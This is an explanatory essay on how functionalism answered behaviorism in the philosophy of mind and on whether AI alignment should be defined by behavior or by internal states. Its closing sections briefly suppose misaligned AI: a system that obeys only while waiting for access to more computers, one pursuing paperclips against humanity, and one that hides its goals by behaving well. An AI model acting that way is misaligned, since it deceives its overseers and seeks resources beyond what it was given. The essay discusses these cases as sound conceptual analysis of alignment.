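# Functionalism after behaviorism, and defining AI alignment by the causal role of internal states

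## What did functionalism keep from behaviorism, and what did it add?

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that a mental state, such as pain, is defined by what typically causes it and what it causes in turn, whatever it is made of. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, largely in answer to behaviorism, the view that talk of mental states is, or should give way to, talk of behavior and dispositions to behave. Both camps describe a mind by how it interacts with its surroundings, and neither bases psychology on private introspection. They disagree about what lies between the stimulus and the response. People who build and study artificial intelligence now face a similar question when they try to say what makes a system "aligned", since they can look only at what the system does or also at the internal states that produce its behavior.

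The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example. Pain might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, some anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. A behaviorist would have accepted the injury and the wincing, to which the functionalist adds the belief, the desire and the anxiety. These causes and effects make up the state's causal role, and the physical or computational state that plays this role in a given system is the role's realizer.

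### Two kinds of behaviorism

Logical behaviorism was a thesis about meaning. It emerged in the early 1930s from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to put philosophy on a scientific footing. Logicians had shown how to treat numbers as sets, and Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, explained that the Circle hoped to treat mental events similarly, as constructions out of actual and possible behavior. Carl Hempel held the strict version, on which every statement about a mental state can be translated, with no loss of meaning, into statements about bodily states and behavior. In the looser version in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), mental words express dispositions, so "she is thirsty" means roughly that she would drink if someone offered her water. Ryle did not think of dispositions as hidden causes. As Ned Block (2007) explains in *What Is Functionalism?*,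 a glass's brittleness, on Ryle's account, is merely the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Logical behaviorism was attractive because it made mental words public. If "toothache" means a tendency to moan and rub one's jaw, it is easy to see how a child learns the word and how anyone applies it to other people. But Putnam complained that no one had ever found even one way to carry out the promised translation.

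Scientific behaviorism was a program for psychology and did not depend on any view about what words mean. John B. Watson proposed early in the 20th century that behavior has no mental causes, and B. F. Skinner and others developed the idea over the following decades. Jerry Fodor's *O Problema Mente-Corpo* (1981; English title "The Mind-Body Problem") describes the psychologist's job on this view as cataloguing the laws that connect stimuli with responses. This limited psychology to things anyone can observe, such as a flash of light or a lever press, and excluded feelings, which only the subject can introspect. The program also promised to avoid a regress. A psychologist who explains behavior by inner representations seems to need an inner reader to interpret them, and then has to explain the reader. According to Fodor, many philosophers joined the behaviorists because they saw no better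 materialist option and the alternative appeared to be believing in immaterial minds.

### The missing mental states

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each published the central objection to behaviorism in 1957. The belief that it is going to rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. A behaviorist might translate the belief as a disposition to pick up an umbrella on the way out, but a man who likes getting wet can have the belief without being disposed to do that or anything else to avoid the rain.

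Block points out that a behaviorist can't repair this by saying that the person would take an umbrella "other things being equal", because only further mental states can fill in that phrase. His example is the desire for an ice-cream cone. A person who wants one will reach for it only if she knows that it is an ice-cream cone and not a tube of axle grease, and only if she does not think that eating it would defeat a more important desire, such as losing weight. Each of these conditions would need its own behavioral translation, which would bring in more beliefs and desires, so the behaviorist never reaches a sentence free of mental words.

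Laboratory behaviorism ran into much the same trouble. Experimenters usually kept their rats well below normal body weight so that food would work as a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experimenters were therefore assuming the animals were hungry and wanted to eat. Researchers who experiment on people similarly assume that their subjects understand the instructions and wish to cooperate. Critics such as Noam Chomsky argued that behaviorism's early successes depended on such variables, which the experimenters controlled without stating them. For Fodor, the strongest evidence against behaviorism was that psychologists needed increasingly elaborate mental states and processes in their explanations as the field matured, although behaviorists had predicted that such talk would drop away.

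The umbrella case shows that one belief can go with many kinds of behavior. Putnam attacked behaviorism by arguing that a mental state could exist with no characteristic behavior at all. In *Brains and Behavior* he imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, including wincing, screaming and sweating. They dislike pain as much as anyone, and will tell you in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. Because a behaviorist could point to their children, who presumably still cry, Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the ideology. The behaviorist could still appeal to the spoken reports, so Putnam also imagines an "X-world" whose inhabitants pretend not to know what pain is, while each of them thinks privately that another minute of it will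 make him scream.

If that story contains no hidden contradiction, then the statement that someone is in pain entails no statement about behavior, "not even a behavioral statement with a 'normally' or a 'probably' in it", as Putnam puts it. He compares the word "pain" to the name of a disease. Doctors once knew polio only by its symptoms. When they found the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. The name had always stood for whatever normally caused the symptoms. Putnam thinks "pain" works in a similar way, and that the behaviorists had tried to construct a cause out of its effects.

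Later writers often tell the story with actors, who do not appear in Putnam's paper. In Block's version, a community of perfect actors feels pain but has all the behavioral dispositions of people who do not, so no behavioral disposition is necessary for pain. A matching community of perfect pretenders feels no pain but has all the dispositions of people in pain, so none is sufficient either. A behaviorist can object that the actors are disposed to scream if they give up their ideology. This is true, but giving up an ideology is a change of belief. The behaviorist has therefore described the disposition by mentioning another mental state, which is the same problem as in the umbrella example.

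Another objection is that the X-world is untestable, since by hypothesis nobody could tell its inhabitants from creatures that feel no pain. Putnam replied that the hypothesis only rules out telling them apart by behavior, so scientists could still examine their brains. If a certain electrical spike accompanies pain in ordinary people, finding it in an X-worlder would prove little, because the correlation may not hold for such an unusual creature. But suppose scientists detect brain waves that a fairly simple scheme decodes into coherent English, and that in ordinary people the decoded sentences match what they are thinking. If the same scheme yields complaints of pain from an X-worlder's brain, chance is not a serious explanation. Putnam still allowed that later evidence might overturn the result, such as a second kind of wave that decodes into boasts about having fooled the scientists.

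The whole argument relies on science fiction, so it has different force against the two kinds of behaviorism. A claim about meaning has to hold in every case one can coherently describe, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. Watson and Skinner, however, were making an empirical claim about actual organisms. The hungry rats and the later course of psychology counted against that claim.

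### Causes that act on one another

Functionalists kept the behaviorist idea that mental states are defined by their relations, and added causal relations to other internal states. Fodor describes the situation of the mid-1960s as a dilemma for materialists. Logical behaviorists were right that mental properties are relational, so having a headache means standing in a certain pattern of relations, regardless of what is inside the head. Identity theorists, who held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, were right that mental states are real causes. Neither group could accept both claims, but functionalists can, because the relations that define a mental state include causal ones.

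Functionalism kept behaviorism's use of inputs and outputs as fixed points. In a functional description, the words for stimuli and behavior keep their ordinary meaning, and the words for internal states get theirs from their direct or indirect connections to those fixed points. Functionalism also kept public testability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a psychologist can refer to beliefs and desires without giving up objectivity, provided that she introduces them as states that together help to produce behavior and does not identify them by introspection alone. Block later argued in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists repeat the behaviorists' mistake of attributing minds to things that have none, because inputs and outputs are the only fixed points in their account of the mind.

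Block lists two things that functionalism added. The first is the claim that mental states are real causes. Ryle treated saying that someone is in pain as a summary of what that person would do, but David Lewis and David Armstrong, two of the main functionalists, insisted that stimuli cause something in the person, which in turn causes behavior. The second is the connections among mental states. A headache leads someone to take an aspirin only if they also want to be rid of the headache and believe that aspirin exists and that it helps. Functionalists included these further states in the definition, whereas behaviorists had tried to translate them into terms of behavior one at a time.

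This also explains why Putnam's stoics are less of a problem for functionalism. Their pain still causes dislike and a strong urge to scream, but a stronger desire overrides the urge. They therefore fit the encyclopedia's sample definition, in which pain causes wincing only when there is no stronger conflicting desire. But Putnam also imagined a species that feels pain only in the presence of a magnetic field. If its members became stoics too, their pain would have neither its usual causes nor its usual effects on behavior. A functionalist would then have to identify it as pain solely by its links to their other mental states.

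Block argues that functionalism is not a version of behaviorism, though some writers have defined "behaviorism" broadly enough to include it. By his test, a definition of pain is not behaviorist if it allows for a system that is not in pain but would behave in all possible circumstances exactly as if it were. Functionalist definitions allow for such a system, because two systems with identical behavior may differ internally, and the difference may determine which mental states each has.

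### A drink machine

The early functionalists had a concrete model for this, the machine table, which is a complete list of instructions for a device with a finite number of internal states. For every combination of state and input, it specifies the device's output and next state. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke. The version here follows Fodor, who sets the price at ten cents; lecture notes from MIT (2010) use the same table. The machine accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two states, S1 and S2.

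| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Drink; go to S1 |
| Dime | Drink; stay in S1 | Drink and a nickel in change; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine starts in S1 and a customer inserts a nickel, a dime, two more nickels and another dime. The first nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S2. The dime then produces a drink and a nickel in change, and the machine returns to S1. The next nickel again produces nothing, the one after it produces a drink, and the last dime produces a drink and leaves the machine in S1. The customer has put in 35 cents and received three ten-cent drinks and five cents in change.

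Within that short run, the same input, a nickel, had two different effects. No rule of the form "if a nickel goes in, then such-and-such comes out" can be true of this machine. Fodor contrasts it with a second machine that takes only dimes and gives a drink for each. That machine has a single state, which a behaviorist can describe completely as a disposition to deliver a drink when a dime goes in. The first machine's states, S1 and S2, are also dispositions in a sense, but each disposes the machine to enter the other, among other things, so a full description of either state has to refer to the other.

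Block notes that no functionalist believes a Coke machine wants anything, though he tries describing S1 as wanting ten cents and S2 as wanting five. The idea is that a vastly larger table might define a person's desires as this one defines S1 and S2. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) use a mousetrap to distinguish behavioral kinds from functional ones. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, however its insides are organized, so "mousetrap" is both a behavioral and a functional kind. The slides class a vending machine with several internal states as a functional kind only.

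A behaviorist can describe the drink machine without mentioning internal states by writing a rule that covers the whole history of coins: add up everything inserted so far, subtract the price of the drinks and the change already given, and deliver a drink whenever the remainder reaches ten cents. This rule gets every output right, but it leaves open how the machine keeps track of the first nickel until the second is inserted. One machine might use a lever with two positions, and another might keep a running total of every coin since its installation. The history rule is true of both. So is the two-state table, because one can sort the second machine's totals into those that leave five cents in credit and those that leave none. Only a finer table, with a separate state for each total, would distinguish the two machines. How much a functional description adds to a behavioral one therefore depends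 on its level of detail. Block later used the general point that the same behavior can have different internal causes to argue against purely behavioral tests of intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a stored table.

Machine tables have two other limits as a model of the mind. The first is that a drink machine is in exactly one state at a time, whereas a person can have an itch, a plan for the evening and a belief about the weather all at once. Most functionalists therefore gave up tables and now define many mental states together with a Ramsey sentence, which is a theory rewritten so that its theoretical names are replaced by "there are states such that...". The second limit, which Block raises in a note, is that a device satisfies a table as long as the listed conditionals are true of it, even if an outside agent makes them true by moving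 the device from state to state. Defining a mental state by its causal role requires more, because the states themselves must do the causing.

### One role, many materials

Nothing in the table refers to metal, springs or electricity. A builder could make the drink machine out of almost anything, and Block observes that its parts could even be scattered across the world and communicate by radio. Physically different states can play the same causal role, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Functionalists expect mental states to be multiply realizable too. On their view, creatures with silicon brains would be in pain if they had states that were caused by injury and led to distress and avoidance in the right way.

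Putnam made this the main argument against the identity theory. According to Block, Putnam compared mental states with the states of a machine table in a 1960 paper but declined to identify the two, then moved toward identifying them over the following years. He proposed the identification as a hypothesis in 1967, in a paper reprinted as Putnam (1975), *The nature of mental states*. He suggests there that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. The machine table is probabilistic, so a state and an input fix only the chances of each next state and each movement. Putnam could say little about what the table for a creature that feels pain would contain, except that it would need something like a ranking of preferences, some capacity to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage and whose signals rank very low among the creature's preferences.

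Putnam argued against the identity theory by pointing out how much its defenders have to show. If pain is a brain state, they must find one physical and chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and mollusks whenever they are in pain, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and came out nearly identical, and the physical basis of pain might have done the same. But identity theorists make this claim about every psychological state, so the theory would be refuted if even one state that octopuses and mammals share, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that biologists would find one. He dismissed as ad hoc the suggestion that "this state or that state" could be called a single physical state.

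In defense of identity theory, Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis proposed a separate identity for each species, with pain as one brain state in dogs and another in people. Block replies that this sidesteps the question of what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim also remarked that the less a creature's nervous system resembles ours, the less tempted we are to credit it with sensations. Block answers that the creatures in Kim's examples also have a much more primitive functional organization than ours, so the examples don't show whether our reluctance comes from the difference in nervous system or in functional organization. None of these exchanges proves that minds are multiply realizable, though the octopus argument does show how much an identity theorist has to claim. Putnam called his own hypothesis vague and conceded that working it out in detail would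 be as utopian a task as working out the rival theory.

### How many philosophers accept it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says functionalism was fully articulated and became popular in the last third of the 20th century, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as still the most widely accepted theory of the nature of mental states. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers polled professional philosophers, is a rough check on that claim. Functionalism was the most popular answer, though well short of a majority. About 33% of respondents accepted or leaned toward it, compared with about 22% for dualism (the view that the mind is not physical) and 13% for the identity theory.

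The question behind those figures was about consciousness, however, which has always given functionalists the most trouble. Fodor conceded this in 1981. He wrote that two people's color experiences might have exactly the same causes and effects even though one person sees red where the other sees green, in which case causal role does not settle what an experience is like. He thought functionalists had done much better with states such as beliefs, which are about something and can be true or false. The survey result is therefore a poor guide to how many philosophers would accept a functional account of beliefs, desires and goals, the part of the theory that matters most for alignment.

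### Alignment, weights and activations

In AI research, an "aligned" system is broadly one that reliably acts as its designers or users intend, or in the interests of the people it affects. These standards can conflict, for example when a user asks for something that would harm a third party, and researchers disagree about which should come first. Alignment is also separate from ability, because a very capable system can be badly misaligned and a weak one can fail at a task even though it is pursuing it as intended.

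Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the system is in use. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, and they change from one input to the next. The weights are closer to the drink machine's table, and the activations are closer to its current state. The comparison is loose, because an engineer can read the machine's table at a glance, whereas researchers have to discover the role of any given activation by experiment.

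## How does a functional definition of a mental state work?

Researchers have to specify a causal role before they can look for the state that plays it, whether in a brain or in a network's activations. Pain's role is awkward to specify because it involves belief, desire and anxiety, and a definition that relies on those words leaves them unexplained. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, developed the now-standard solution, building on a technique of the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

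### Names that come from a story

Lewis begins with a detective in the drawing room of a country house, who explains the murder of Mr. Body by telling a long story about three conspirators he calls X, Y and Z. X was once Body's business partner in Uganda, Y planted a time bomb in the attic, X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The detective never explains these names, which are new to the listeners, but by the end everyone understands that X is whoever did the things X does in the story, and the same goes for Y and Z. They can work this out because they already knew all the other words, such as "attic" and "bomb".

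The detective could have started with "There are three people, X, Y and Z, such that..." and explained the crime equally well. That version is the story's Ramsey sentence. If the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

Lewis argued that a claim such as "pain is a certain brain state" follows deductively from two premises. The first is that pain is whatever plays a certain causal role, which he took to be part of what "pain" means. The second is that a certain neural state plays that role, which physiologists would have to discover. Philosophers had usually treated such claims as extra assumptions that scientists adopt to make their theories simpler, which Lewis thought was a mistake.

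If the story fits nobody, "X" names nothing. In 1972 Lewis said the same about a story that fits two trios, because the detective had implied that only one trio did it. In a later paper, *Reduction of Mind*, he instead preferred to say that the names would be ambiguous.

### The sentence for pain

Lewis defines a mental state by treating psychology as the story and the mental terms as the unfamiliar names. Block illustrates the method in four steps, using a theory of pain he calls "ridiculously simple".

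1. Collect the generalizations. Pin pricks cause pain. Pain causes worry. Pain causes loud noises. Worry causes brow wrinkling.
2. Join them with "and" to make one long sentence.
3. Replace each mental term with a variable, using the same variable every time the term occurs. "Pain" becomes x₁ and "worry" becomes x₂.
4. Put "there are states x₁ and x₂ such that" at the front, which logicians write with the symbol ∃.

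The result is the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

∃x₁∃x₂ (pin pricks cause x₁ & x₁ causes x₂ & x₁ causes loud noises & x₂ causes brow wrinkling)

A creature is in pain if and only if there are two states, x₁ and x₂, related in this way and the creature is in x₁. It is worried if and only if there are two such states and it is in x₂. In Lewis's general notation, a theory T with mental terms t₁ to tₙ has the Ramsey sentence ∃x₁...∃xₙ T[x₁...xₙ], and the terms name, in order, the states that uniquely make T true.

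Even this short sentence requires more than the right behavior. A doll could have two separate circuits, each with its own sensor under the skin. When a pin goes in, one circuit sounds a buzzer and the other wrinkles the doll's brow. The doll responds to every pin prick as the theory predicts, but it doesn't satisfy the sentence, because nothing in the buzzer circuit causes anything in the brow circuit. An engineer could make it satisfy the sentence by removing the second sensor and having the buzzer circuit trigger the brow circuit. An observer who could only prick the doll and watch would notice no difference.

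A serious theory would be far longer. Lewis expected most of its generalizations to have the same form: someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus will tend, with some probability, to enter certain further mental states and to respond in a certain way. The theory does not need a variable for each possible belief, because Lewis counts belief as a single state that relates a person to a proposition, much as temperature in centigrade relates an object to a number.

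### Why the definition is not circular

Behaviorists got stuck on cases like the umbrella because they were translating one mental term at a time. A Ramsey sentence keeps the connection between the belief about rain and the desire to stay dry, but removes the words "belief" and "desire". The only descriptive words left are those for stimuli, behavior and causal relations, which everyone already understood. Lewis later called this kind of definition a "package deal". Suppose common-sense psychology had only three mental terms, L, M and N. The theory would describe one complicated role for three states together, and M would be the second state in any trio that fills it.

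This solution works only if the words for behavior are free of mental meaning, and many of them are not. Saying that a player kicked the ball to a teammate assumes a lot about what she wanted and believed. A physicist could instead describe the angle of her knee and the speed of her foot, but ordinary people don't know these facts, so they can hardly be part of what ordinary words mean. Lewis suggests describing the movement by what it would have done in suitable surroundings. Her body moved in a way that would have sent the ball within a teammate's reach if the ball had been in front of her on level ground and the teammate some distance away. This description doesn't assume any mental states, since it could also be true of a mindless machine thrashing about in space.

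Block also objects that even if ordinary meaning supports the theory, it does not support the final definition. Someone who agrees that pain is by definition the cause of worry, and that worry is the effect of pain, has not agreed that pain is by definition the cause of *something*, which is all that remains once the word "worry" is removed. This objection does not challenge the logic of the method, but it means that a functionalist needs some reason beyond how people use the word "pain" to think that a Ramsey sentence captures what pain is.

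### Common sense or psychology?

The method works on any theory, so functionalists have to choose one. Analytic functionalists, including Lewis, take the causal roles from common sense, because they regard the definition as an account of what mental words mean, and a word's meaning has to be something its speakers know. Lewis therefore admits only platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. Psychofunctionalists take the roles from whatever turns out to be the best empirical psychology.

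Common-sense platitudes are too sparse to define some mental states. Block's example is the taste of tannin in wine, which wine drinkers recognize at once, although there are no platitudes about its causes or effects. If there is another such sensation, the platitudes will not distinguish the two, and an analytic functionalist has to count them as one. Platitudes also apply only to people with working bodies. Block imagines that surgeons routinely take out people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio, and that one day an accident destroys a body while its brain is away. The brain can presumably go on thinking and wanting things, although none of its states now leads to any behavior. A psychofunctionalist can handle this case by counting nerve impulses as the inputs and outputs, but an analytic functionalist does not have that option.

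A psychofunctionalist can also define states that are not part of common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Fodor, in which psychologists explain forgetting by the decay of a memory trace. They identify this process by what it does, whatever its chemistry. They can likewise distinguish depression from sadness when people cannot do so by common sense, and can drop a supposed condition such as hysteria if they find no evidence for it. The risk is that the best psychology of the future may contain nothing much like a belief. Its Ramsey sentence would then not tell anyone what beliefs are, and critics say that psychofunctionalists would have changed the subject.

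### Too many minds, or too few

Block argues that every version of functionalism attributes minds either to too many things, which he calls liberalism, or to too few, which he calls chauvinism. His simplest case of liberalism is a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states connected as a toy theory of pain requires. The machine meets the theory's definition of pain but obviously feels nothing.

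A functionalist will reply that the theory was too simple, so Block imagines a system that satisfies a theory as complicated as anyone likes. He describes a body that looks human but has a crowd of tiny men inside its hollow head. Each man handles one square of a machine table that describes a particular person. When the card on the wall shows his letter and his light comes on, he presses a button and changes the card. In a larger version, the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio, and for an hour they run an artificial body together. Both systems have the functional organization of a human being, and Block finds it hard to believe that either has a mind. He concedes that such intuitions are unreliable, and that a brain does not look like something that would have a mind either. But we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we have no comparable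 evidence about either of these systems. This and the other objections from conscious experience apply to feelings such as pain, not to beliefs and desires, which Block thinks depend on functional organization in a way that feelings may not.

A more detailed theory excludes more of these systems, but it also excludes creatures that ought to count as having mental states. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, read our novels and argue with our philosophers, but psychologists on both planets discover that the two species process information very differently. Martians might store a great deal in memory where we compute, or reason from many axioms and few rules where we do the reverse. If beliefs and desires are defined by the best theory of human psychology, Martians have none, and Block thinks denying them these states would be crude prejudice.

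Block finds the same dilemma in the inputs and outputs. Defining them as nerve impulses excludes anything without nerves, including machines, and defining them as arm and leg movements excludes snakes. A functionalist could instead write only "input 1" and "output 1", but then almost anything could count as having a mind. A rich enough hobbyist could rearrange the economy of Bolivia until its credits, debits and growth rates were related to one another just as his own mental states are. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy would still not have a mind.

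He claims only that the argument shifts the burden of proof to functionalists, who have to describe inputs and outputs in a way that avoids both liberalism and chauvinism. He also allows that the problem of the Martians would disappear if scientists could develop a psychology that covered every creature with a mind, though he sees no way of telling whether they could. Anyone who defines a state by its causal role has to choose how much detail to include, and both faults come from that choice. The more detail the definition includes, the fewer systems it fits.

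### Is pain the role or the state that plays it?

Suppose that in humans the stimulation of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber, plays the pain role. Functionalists agree that a person whose C-fibers are stimulated is in pain, but they disagree about what the pain is. Role functionalists identify it with the higher-level property of being in some state or other that plays the role. Realizer functionalists identify it with the particular state that plays the role, which in humans is C-fiber stimulation.

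Block uses the word "carburetor" to illustrate an ambiguity in functional definitions. The word can refer to a role, which is mixing gasoline with air and passing the mixture on. It can also refer to the role's realizer, the metal object that does this job, which may be one kind of object in a Mercedes and another in a Ford. The same ambiguity explains a disagreement among the early functionalists. Lewis and Armstrong, who were talking about realizers, thought functionalism showed that mental states are probably brain states, while Putnam and Fodor, who were talking about roles, thought it showed that they probably are not.

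The role view has the advantage that a human and a Martian can literally share a state. On the realizer view, human pain and Martian pain are different states if something other than C-fibers plays the role in Martians. Lewis accepted this. He identified pain with a physical state separately for each species, and allowed that an identity might even hold only for one person. Many functionalists think he gave up the main attraction of the theory. According to Block, Lewis treated "pain" like "the winning number", which may be 37 this week even though 37 is not what all winning numbers have in common. Lewis agreed that *having pain* is a functional property that humans and Martians can share, so the dispute is partly about whether the word "pain" names that property or the state that plays the role.

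### The exclusion problem

Some philosophers identify mental states with their realizers because of a causal argument that Kim developed. When someone stubs a toe, feels pain and winces, we ordinarily assume that the pain caused the wince. But if C-fiber stimulation realizes the pain, and physical laws connect that stimulation with wincing, then the stimulation fully explains the wince. The higher-level property of being in some state that plays the pain role then seems to contribute nothing to causing it. A role functionalist could insist that this property also causes the wince, but Kim replies that every such action would then have two causes, each sufficient by itself, as when two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment.

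For a realizer functionalist, pain and C-fiber stimulation do not compete as causes, since the pain is the stimulation and therefore causes whatever the stimulation causes. Lewis (1966) had earlier started from a similar premise in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, where he argued that anyone who thinks physical events have only physical explanations must accept that experiences are physical states. Still, his distinction between "pain" and "having pain" does not fully answer Kim, because humans and Martians share only the property of having pain, and one can also ask what that property causes.

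The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies in defense of the claim that roles have effects. One is that Kim's standard for causes is too strict, because it would also deprive the large-scale properties in biology or geology of any effects. Its defenders often say that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or something close to that. They then have to separate real causes from things that merely accompany them, and critics doubt that they can. Stephen Yablo compares pain and its realizer to red and scarlet. If a scarlet card sets off a sensor that responds to every shade of red, it is natural to say that the card's being red set it off, since any other shade of red would have done so too. Others suggest that the causal powers of a mental property are simply some of the powers of its realizer, so the two would not compete, just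 as a part does not compete with the whole.

Role functionalists have another difficulty that realizer functionalists avoid. If pain is by definition a state that causes wincing, then "he winced because he was in pain" tells us very little. One answer is that pain also has effects outside its definition, which psychologists can discover. They might find, for example, that pain makes people more resilient. A state's role therefore explains most when the behavior to be explained is not already part of the state's definition.

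### When two creatures differ slightly

Functionalists avoid circularity by defining all mental states together, but this also makes each definition depend on the entire theory. Changing one generalization changes the Ramsey sentence, and therefore the definition of every mental state in it. Philosophers call this holism, and it has odd consequences. If part of pain's role is to produce the belief that something is wrong with one's body, an animal that cannot form that belief cannot have our pains. A person who cannot feel pain also cannot share all our beliefs. Two people who reason a little differently might have no mental states in common.

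Lewis replies that a creature's states need only satisfy most of the theory. If the detective said that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37, the story would strictly be true of nobody, but no one would conclude that Y does not exist. "Y" names the person who fits the story best, provided that person fits it well enough and better than anyone else. Lewis allows for similar errors in the theory of mind by requiring only that at least one combination containing most of the platitudes be true, rather than all the platitudes together. If no states come near to satisfying the theory, its terms name nothing, and there are no pains or beliefs.

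For Block's theory of pain, this means that two states qualify if they satisfy at least three of the four generalizations. A creature whose worry never wrinkles its brow can now be in pain, which is what Lewis wanted. But the doll with two separate circuits also qualifies, because pin pricks cause a state that sounds the buzzer, and another state wrinkles the brow. The doll fails only the generalization that pain causes worry, which was the only one that connected two internal states. A theory with hundreds of platitudes would be much harder to satisfy by accident, but if they all count equally, states can still qualify without satisfying the ones that matter most. Block makes a related point about sensations such as the taste of tannin: two different mental states are more likely to look alike if a theory only has to be mostly true of them.

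A theorist can prevent this by requiring some generalizations to hold and applying Lewis's rule only to the rest. Lewis considers doing this, without endorsing it, for the claim that people believe they are in pain only when they are. Requiring "pain causes worry" to hold would exclude the doll. The theorist then has to say which generalizations are required and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hardest for analytic functionalists, who must separate what is part of the meaning of "pain" from what merely happens to be true of pain.

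## Is an AI system aligned because of what it does or because of what goes on inside it?

Functionalists can define pain by starting from a list of causes and effects that most people accept. AI researchers have no such list for alignment, and they disagree about whether the definition should include a system's internal states. Some define an aligned system by its behavior and others by what it is trying to do.

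### Trying to help

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment". His example of a system without it was one that works against humanity because it wants a lot of paperclips.

Christiano defines alignment by motive, using a human assistant as his model. Suppose the assistant thinks the boss likes apples and buys some, but the boss prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the boss wanted. Better information would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. By the same reasoning, an aligned system could build an unaligned successor by accident.

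Jan Leike and colleagues gave a behavioral definition the same year. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), they ask how to create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They add that an agent has to understand those intentions, or it may do something the user never wanted, such as exploiting a bug in its simulator. But they treat understanding as a means to the intended behavior, and define alignment by the behavior itself.

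The apple errand is aligned on Christiano's definition but not on Leike's, because the boss wanted oranges. The reverse is true of a system that does everything its user asks only because it is waiting for access to more computers. While it waits, its behavior matches the user's intentions, but it is not trying to do what the user wants. Leike and his colleagues say that an agent should achieve its user's intentions "robustly", which would exclude this system if it later stopped cooperating. If it never got that access, its behavior would continue to match the user's intentions.

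Wei Dai objected that the motivational definition treats urgent problems as matters of competence rather than alignment. A well-meaning system might lack the skill to protect people's values from manipulation by other AI systems, and calling it aligned makes that failure sound less serious than it is.

Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise. He did not know how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and he warned against assuming that a system's motive is whatever its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. His definition depends on the mental word "trying", which nobody has defined for machines. Lewis's method was meant to define mental words of this kind.

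### Two meanings of "functional"

In December 2024 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, asked whether alignment is a purely functional property. He used "functional" to mean that alignment depends only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs. He asked, for example, whether it is acceptable for a system to have a bad thought that a subroutine then cancels.

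This use of "functional" comes from mathematics. In *Behavior versus structure*, the research group Dovetail explains that a mathematical function is just a set of input-output pairs, with no information about how anything produces the outputs. In the philosophy of mind, "functional" has almost the opposite sense, because a functionalist defines a state partly by its effects on other internal states. A philosopher would say that the forum user was asking whether to be a behaviorist about alignment.

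Several people replied that only outputs matter. One wrote that how a system thinks is irrelevant and that the danger is what it can do in the world, such as earning money, buying server capacity or hacking into computers. Another suggested that a system may have to imagine terrible actions to reject them, so bad thoughts may be part of how it reaches good results. This person made an exception for a system whose internal computation involves terrible suffering, however useful its answers are.

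Another argument is that researchers should not judge a system's alignment by its thoughts, because they cannot yet read those thoughts reliably. This is a good reason to test outputs, but a poor reason to define alignment by them. Doctors who could diagnose polio only by its symptoms still did not think the symptoms were the disease.

The forum post *The Dissolution of AI Safety* explicitly defines alignment by behavior. It says that a language model is "by definition" aligned if its text consistently reflects human value judgments. It argues that the model has no memory, because its weights stay fixed during use and it discards its activations when it finishes, so it has nowhere to keep a private opinion that differs from what it writes. This rules out a secret plan that the model forms in one conversation and remembers in the next. But a rule in the fixed weights could make the model treat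 a certain kind of input differently every time, without memory. One reader also pointed out that people choose to discard the activations and could use the same models in other ways.

A thought experiment from the same debate concerns a system that simulates a copy of Satan, ranks possible sentences by how much he would like them, picks one from near the bottom of the ranking and then deletes him. Suppose that everything the system writes is kind and useful. The example was a challenge to people who judge a system by its internal states, since it seems odd to call this one misaligned merely because it contains a Satan. But it is a problem only for those who think that any evil state makes the whole system evil. People who judge an internal state by what it causes can also call the system aligned, because Satan's preferences lead it to write what he would hate, though they might worry that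 a bug could reverse the ranking.

### Behaviorism about an AI system's values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more careful case for behaviorism in 2025. He compared the common worry that an AI system might only mimic human values without "truly" caring about them to debates about whether language models truly understand or chess programs truly think, which no obvious experiment could settle. He suspects that people see themselves as very different from machines because they mostly understand how the machines work but cannot observe how their own minds work. He therefore suggests that researchers talk about reward functions, value functions and behavior instead of "caring" and "wanting". He asks anyone who thinks a caring system differs from a mimic to predict a situation in which the two would act differently.

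Millidge makes an exception for deception. A system that is hiding its goals behaves well while it pretends, so he accepts that researchers would have to break it into parts and test them separately.

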